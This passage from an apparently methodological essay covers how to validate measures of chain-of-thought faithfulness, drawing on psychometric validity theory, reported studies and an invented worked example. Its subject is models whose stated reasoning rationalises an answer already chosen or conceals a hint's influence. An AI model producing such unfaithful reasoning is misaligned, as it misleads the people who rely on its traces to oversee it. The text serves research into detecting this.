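Only the 0.616 score is significantly better than chance. A probe given the question without the trace scored 0.413 on the same task, so question difficulty probably doesn't explain the result. When the hinted traces came from logic questions instead of mathematics, the pattern reversed, with some transfer for Qwen (0.553) and none for Llama. Angdembay and colleagues treat the logic result as exploratory.

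They conclude that instructed traces, although the easiest to produce and control, are a poor substitute for unfaithfulness that arises without instructions. A plausible reason is that a model that knows it must defend a given answer may write differently from one that a bias has influenced, and a probe can learn that difference.

But the poor transfer could also come from errors in the human labels. Researchers know what produced the instructed traces, whereas the experts had to guess what produced the others. Poor transfer shows that the two sets differ, but not which one better represents unfaithfulness.

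Many of the switches that Angdembay and colleagues attributed to the hint could have happened without it, because the models' answers varied from run to run. When they asked Llama the original questions again without the hint, it solved 59% of the problems it had previously got wrong. They repeated the transfer test with the 47 hinted traces whose problems Llama had failed on two further attempts. The AUROC was similar, at 0.596, but no longer significant.

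The probes also measured the model's activity as it reread a finished trace, with the instruction or hint removed, so they could detect only what the model could pick up from the question and the trace. They could not detect any part of the original computation that left no sign in the trace.

The probes failed to transfer even within the human-labelled traces. Those trained on incorrect answers scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on correct ones, and those trained on correct answers scored in the same range on incorrect ones. None of these results was significant. The samples were small, with only 26 unfaithful traces among Llama's correct answers. Still, the experts may have used one label for at least two different things: mistaken reasoning that didn't produce the answer, and a sound-looking argument for an answer the model had already chosen.

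The choice of test cases can also change which measure looks best. Wang and colleagues included BonaFide, a benchmark with constructed cases. With Qwen3, information gain, which is based on how much the question helps to predict the trace, had an AUROC of 0.847 on BonaFide but only 0.516 to 0.692 on the four human-labelled sets. Early answering scored 0.528 on BonaFide, close to chance, but 0.766 on the questions about common misconceptions.

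*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the "ground truth" in such studies depends on the task and on how the cases were constructed. A measure that has passed a test on algebra problems with instructed traces might still miss a doctor's remark that changed the choice of antibiotic. To find out, the pharmacist needs test cases in which such a remark is known to have changed the answer, and others in which it made no difference.

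## Combining the tests in one validation study

Even if faithful traces agree with each other more than unfaithful ones do, the agreement may only reflect something that often accompanies faithfulness, such as a correct answer or clear writing. To rule this out, an evaluator has to measure those things too and check whether agreement correlates more closely with them or with faithfulness.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

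Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, worked out how to make this comparison. They treat every score as reflecting both an attribute and a method of measuring it. In one study they re-examined, schoolchildren rated each other's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test measured the same two traits. The ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with the ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with the test of courtesy. The ratings were reliable (0.82 and 0.80), but mostly reflected something common to all the ratings.

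Campbell and Fiske describe reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. Twenty runs of one prompt, compared using one formula, are about as similar as methods can be, so agreement among them is evidence of reliability, not validity.

Their solution is to measure several attributes, each with several methods, and put all the correlations in one table. The measures of an attribute pass if:

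1. They correlate clearly above zero with each other, despite using different methods.
2. This correlation is higher than any between one of them and a measure that shares neither its attribute nor its method.
3. It is also higher than any between one of them and a measure of a different attribute that uses the same method.
4. The attributes are related in the same pattern whichever methods are used.

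Suppose the pharmacist has 200 patient cases with an agreed right answer and draws 20 traces for each. A language model acts as the judge. It scores how well the traces agree, rates whether the answers are right without seeing the key, and rates the writing. She then measures each attribute without the judge. For faithfulness, she measures dependence, as the "edit effect": how much more often the answer changes when she edits the main reason than when she only rewords it. She checks accuracy against the key and has people rate fluency. This matrix is invented, with reliabilities in parentheses:

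| | Trace agreement | Judged accuracy | Judged fluency | Edit effect | Accuracy by key | Fluency by readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace agreement | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Judged accuracy | 0.40 | (0.85) | | | | |
| Judged fluency | 0.30 | 0.35 | (0.85) | | | |
| Edit effect | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.10 | (0.75) | | |
| Accuracy by key | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.20 | (0.90) | |
| Fluency by readers | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.15 | (0.80) |

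Trace agreement passes here because it correlates at 0.55 with the edit effect, and neither of the two correlates above 0.40 with any measure of accuracy or fluency. The pattern is also the same whichever methods she compares, with faithfulness and accuracy the most closely related pair of attributes and faithfulness and fluency the least closely related.

The next table gives three other sets of correlations she might find for trace agreement, also invented:

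| Correlation of trace agreement with | It measures faithfulness | It measures accuracy | It measures style | It measures the judge's habits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit effect | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Judged accuracy | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Accuracy by key | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Judged fluency | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Fluency by readers | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

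In the accuracy column, trace agreement correlates with correctness whether correctness is scored by the judge or against the key. In the last column, trace agreement correlates well only with the judge's other ratings, so the judge probably gives generally high or low marks. The reliability of trace agreement could be 0.80 in all four cases, so reliability wouldn't help her choose between them.

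The George Washington Social Intelligence Test failed in a similar way. Three of its subtests correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31, but each correlated at 0.31 to 0.48 with the same-format subtest of a general mental alertness test. Campbell and Fiske call this the classic case of a test invalidated by correlating too highly with a measure of something else.

Sampling error makes similar correlations hard to tell apart. With 200 cases, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% interval of about 0.45 to 0.64, and one of 0.40 has an interval of about 0.28 to 0.51. The pharmacist should also estimate an interval for the difference between the correlations. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* notes that more elaborate statistical models often fail to converge on a solution and that researchers disagree about which to use.

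*Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) shows why the comparisons matter. It checked measures of six personality traits in users simulated by language models. Different methods of measuring the same trait had an average correlation of 0.73, and the correlation was significantly above zero in 99% of 360 tests. But only 68% of the tests met all of the first three conditions. On two further datasets, respectfulness and emotional volatility always met these conditions, while creative imagination and intellectual curiosity were often not clearly distinct from other traits.

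### A network of expected relations

The matrix requires a decent second measure of faithfulness, and no existing measure is fully trustworthy. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, faced the same problem with attributes like anxiety. They proposed stating how the attribute should relate to other attributes and to things researchers can observe, then testing as many of these relations as possible. They called this set of relations a nomological network.

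They compare it to the history of the thermometer. People first judged temperature by touch, and mercury columns seemed useful partly because they roughly matched those judgements. But mercury gave more regular results, such as steady melting points, and a theory of heat later explained why it expands. Scientists came to trust the thermometer more than touch. Researchers could likewise come to trust a trace score more than the imperfect criterion they first checked it against, if the score fits enough other evidence.

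If trace agreement measures dependence, the pharmacist might predict that:

- editing the main reason changes the answer more often on questions with high agreement;
- agreement falls when she trains the model to answer directly from the prompt;
- agreement doesn't rise when she lowers the temperature, unless the edit effect rises too.

The last two predictions are doubtful because low sampling temperatures or stock arguments can make traces agree whether or not the answer depends on those traces.

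Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a failed prediction: the test doesn't measure the attribute, the theory is wrong, or the experiment was flawed. Any of these could explain the negative correlation that Bolla and colleagues found between answer agreement and the effect of deleting cited facts. Agreement may be a poor measure of faithfulness, faithful answers may not need to be stable, or the lack of a control for random changes may have produced the result.

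They doubt that one number can usually express a test's validity, and suggest setting bounds instead. If creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 0.40² = 16% of the test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. Likewise, if the pharmacist defines faithfulness as independent of accuracy, the correlation of 0.60 with the answer key in the accuracy column above means that at least 36% of the variance in trace agreement is irrelevant to faithfulness.

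In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers have followed this advice, so nobody knows how valid many popular psychological measures are.

### Training a model on one measure of faithfulness

If several measures capture the same attribute, training a model to do better on one should usually improve its scores on the others. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, using a framework they call FaithMATE. They used three small models (Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B) and two sets of questions, one on science and one on logic.

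The six measures were Lanham and colleagues' four ways of editing a trace, CC-SHAP, and the unlearning test, which changes the model's parameters instead of the text.

For each question, Sun and colleagues sampled 40 traces and scored them with one measure. They then trained the model either to imitate the best-scoring trace or to prefer it to the worst-scoring one, and compared all six scores before and after training. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so they used it only for testing. Adding up their results for both sets of questions gives:

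| Trained on | Tested on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One text-editing measure | A different text-editing measure | 96 of 144 (67%) |
| One text-editing measure | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | Text-editing measures | 36 of 44 (82%) |
| Unlearning | CC-SHAP | 11 of 11 |

Training improved the measure it targeted in 55 of 60 cases (92%), compared with about half expected if training had no real effect. Gains on one text-editing measure carried over to the others only sometimes. Training on added mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. One likely reason is that the paraphrasing score is higher when the answer stays the same after an edit, while the other three text-editing scores are higher when the answer changes.

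Sun and colleagues conclude that training on the parameter-based measure generalizes more consistently. The evidence is moderate. They left out one case, Llama trained by imitation on the logic questions, in which training on unlearning lowered all four text-editing scores. Including it lowers the 82% figure to 75%, still above the 67% for training on text-editing measures.

The shared gains may also reflect something other than faithfulness. Accuracy on the science questions improved in every case, by an average of 6 to 8 percentage points. But higher accuracy can't fully explain the gains, because accuracy hardly changed on the logic questions, where training on one text-editing measure still raised scores on another in 51 of 72 cases. When Sun and colleagues read the traces with the largest gains, many now supported their answers better. In eight cases where only the adding-mistakes score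 rose sharply, training had mainly cut redundant text, shortening the traces from an average of 899 characters to 730, which could have been enough to raise the score.

Campbell and Fiske offer three explanations when two measures of an attribute fail to converge: neither works, one of them measures something else, or there is no single attribute to measure. FaithMATE can't distinguish between these, and Sun and colleagues say they aren't trying to verify the measures. Other comparisons don't settle the question either. Wang and colleagues compared their measure, which is based on internal features, with existing ones. The highest correlation was 0.30, with a score that compares the trace with the model's internal circuits. Young describes faithfulness as a family of constructs after finding that classifiers label the same traces differently.

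Until better evidence appears, evaluators should not average these measures into one faithfulness score. The average could rise because sensitivity to mistakes improved more than stability under paraphrasing declined, and readers could not tell. It is safer to report each measure separately and say which part of faithfulness it is meant to test.

### How keeping only some answers shifts a score

Evaluators sometimes score faithfulness only on questions that the model answered correctly. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, calculate how much this changes the result. Let A be 1 if the model responds appropriately to an edit and 0 if it doesn't, and let C be 1 if its original answer was correct and 0 if it wasn't. The average score over all questions is E[A]. The product AC is 1 only when both are 1, so the average over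 correct answers is E[AC]/E[C]. The shift is therefore:

E[AC]/E[C] − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]·E[C]) / E[C] = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

This needs no assumptions about how the model works. The shift is zero if appropriate responses are equally common among correct and incorrect answers.

Pan and Pan gave GLM-5.3 1,000 arithmetic problems with linked steps. They then gave it each problem again with one intermediate value changed, while a program calculated the new right answer. The response counted as appropriate if the model gave that new answer:

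| Original answer | Appropriate response | Other response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 299 | 216 |
| Incorrect | 208 | 277 |

Over all problems, the score is 507/1,000 = 50.7%. Over the correct ones, it is 299/515 = 58.1%. The formula gives the same gap:

(0.299 − 0.507 × 0.515) / 0.515 = 0.074

This gap of 7.4 percentage points has a 95% interval of 4.3 to 10.4. Three other models had gaps of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, and only the 6.0-point gap was significantly above zero. Problems with fewer steps had more correct answers and often more appropriate responses. The number of steps accounted for 43% of GLM-5.3's gap, and the rest is unexplained.

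The experiment changed a value in the problem, not in the model's trace. It therefore measures whether the model follows a changed problem, and the two versions of a problem are likely to be similarly difficult. The gap may be much larger or smaller for tests that edit the trace, although the formula still applies.

Pan and Pan give an invented example in which scoring only the correct answers reverses the ranking of two models. One model scores 45% on all questions and the other 70%, but on correct answers alone they score 50.4% and 30.8%. The reversal requires rather extreme conditions, including that faithful reasoning almost never succeeds unless the model also has a shortcut.

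The same formula covers an evaluator who keeps only questions on which the samples agree. Let G be 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't:

shift = Cov(A, G) / P(G = 1)

Suppose the model's samples agree on 60% of the pharmacist's cases. The model responds appropriately to edits in 40% of those cases and 70% of the rest, so its score over all cases is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 52%. The covariance is 0.24 − 0.52 × 0.6 = −0.072, and dividing by 0.6 gives a shift of −12 points. If the model more often responded appropriately when its samples agreed than when they disagreed, the shift would be positive.

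Selecting cases by agreement is especially harmful in a study of agreement. If a researcher keeps only cases with perfect agreement, the score no longer varies, so she can't calculate its correlation with anything. Pan and Pan advise scoring every trace where possible, and otherwise stating which traces the score covers. But when a model got the original question wrong, its right answer to the edited version may be a coincidence, which makes those traces harder to score.

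### A full study in order

Before she collects any data, the pharmacist should write down the claim she wants to test and what result would count against it. The claim might be "When this model, at temperature 1, gives the same main reason in most of its runs on one of our hospital cases, its answer is more likely to depend on that reason." A vaguer claim, such as "agreement indicates good reasoning", would let her treat almost any correlation as support.

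Next, she draws cases at random from the hospital's records and writes several wordings of the prompt. She keeps wrong answers and cases with poor agreement. For each case, she samples 20 traces, picks one at random and records how many of the other 19 give the same main reason. She sets half the cases aside for the final test and uses the rest to choose a formula and a cut-off. If a third of traces are unfaithful, she needs about 300 cases in the test half to get 100 unfaithful traces.

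She then estimates the reliability of the agreement score from two separate batches of traces per case. If the reliability is low, a weak correlation with a criterion may just mean that she needs more samples.

She now has to check the score against at least two criteria that work differently but test the same part of faithfulness. To test dependence, she could edit her ordinary model's traces and also test agreement on versions of the model trained to use or ignore their traces. Two kinds of text edit would pair poorly because they could share the same weaknesses. A hint test would be different enough, but it measures disclosure, so it belongs in a separate analysis. Computing time may limit her choice. In the FaithMATE study, early answering took 0.04 seconds per trace and unlearning took 20 minutes. At that rate, unlearning would take about 67 hours for 200 traces.

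If agreement predicts both criteria, she has to check whether it adds anything to simpler information. Psychometricians call this incremental validity. A partial correlation measures the relationship between two scores after removing what a third can predict of each. With agreement as g, the edit effect as f and accuracy as c:

r(g, f given c) = (r_gf − r_gc·r_fc) / √((1 − r_gc²)(1 − r_fc²))

In the invented matrix that supports agreement, controlling for accuracy barely lowers the correlation between agreement and the edit effect, from 0.55 to 0.53. In the accuracy column, the correlation falls from 0.20 to 0.10, and with 200 cases the 95% interval for 0.10 includes zero. She should also control for difficulty and trace length, using a regression. For yes-or-no labels, she can predict faithfulness from accuracy, difficulty and trace length, then check whether adding agreement improves the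 predictions on the cases she set aside.

Imperfect controls can make agreement look more useful than it is. Suppose agreement correlates with difficulty at 0.7, the edit effect correlates with difficulty at 0.5, and the two are related only through difficulty. They would then correlate with each other at 0.35. Controlling for a perfect measure of difficulty would reduce this to zero, but controlling for a measure with a reliability of 0.6 would leave a partial correlation of 0.18. Controls can also remove too much. If faithful reasoning helps the model reach correct answers, adjusting for accuracy removes part of a real effect. The researcher should report the results with and without the controls.

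Finally, she repeats the test on new tasks and models without changing the formula or the cut-off. If she adjusts either to fit the new data, she needs fresh data to test the adjusted version.

### How many traces the study needs

Suppose the final test has 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful traces, each from a different case, and low agreement identifies the unfaithful ones with an AUROC of 0.65. The Hanley–McNeil formula estimates the variance of an AUROC, a, from n_u unfaithful and n_f faithful traces:

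Var(a) = [a(1 − a) + (n_u − 1)(q₁ − a²) + (n_f − 1)(q₂ − a²)] / (n_u·n_f)

where q₁ = a/(2 − a) and q₂ = 2a²/(1 + a). Here q₁ is 0.481 and q₂ is 0.512, which gives a standard error of 0.039 and a 95% interval of about 0.57 to 0.73.

This is better than guessing, but not clearly better than checking whether the answer is wrong, which had an AUROC of 0.70 on the human-labelled traces in FaithCoT-Bench. It would also be a weak screening tool. If scores for faithful and unfaithful traces are normally distributed with equal variance, a cut-off that flags 20% of faithful traces would catch only about 38% of unfaithful ones.

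With 20 traces in each group, the interval would run from 0.48 to 0.82, so she couldn't rule out guessing. With 400 in each, it would narrow to between 0.61 and 0.69. Several traces from the same case add less information than the same number from different cases. If each group's 100 traces came from 20 cases, five per case, and the scores within a case correlated at 0.5, each group would provide only about as much information as 33 independent traces, and the interval would be roughly 0.52 to 0.78.

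### What each result would let an evaluator claim

| Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Agreement scores from separate batches barely correlate | None about individual questions until she takes more samples |
| Agreement is reliable, but she has applied no criterion | The model tends to repeat its reasons more on some questions than on others |
| Agreement predicts correct answers but not faithfulness | Low agreement can flag answers to recheck |
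| Agreement predicts one criterion for dependence but not the other | Agreement is related to the result of that test, for reasons still to be found |
| Agreement predicts both, but adds nothing to accuracy, difficulty and length | Agreement may be a convenient substitute for those measures on similar questions |
| Agreement predicts both and adds to the simpler measures | Higher agreement is evidence of dependence for this model and kind of question |
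| The same result holds on new tasks and models | The claim about dependence extends to similar tasks and models |
| High agreement predicts less dependence, even with controls for random changes | High agreement is a warning sign for this model and kind of question |
| The AUROC interval includes both 0.5 and useful values | The study was too small to decide |
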